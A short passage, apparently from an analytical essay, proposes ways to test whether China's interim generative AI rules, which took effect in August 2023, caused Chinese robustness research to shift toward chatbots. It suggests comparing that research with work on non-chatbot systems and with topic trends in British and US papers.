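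Published papers could help test the other explanations. The interim rules cover generative AI services for the public but not, for example, a factory robot's vision system. If robustness research grew much faster on chatbots than on such systems after the rules took effect in August 2023, regulation would be a likely cause, although researchers everywhere were moving to chatbots. Papers from Britain or the United States could show how large that shift was. If the mix of topics there changed in the same way at the same time, cost and conference custom would explain more of the change in Chinese papers than any Chinese rule or grant.
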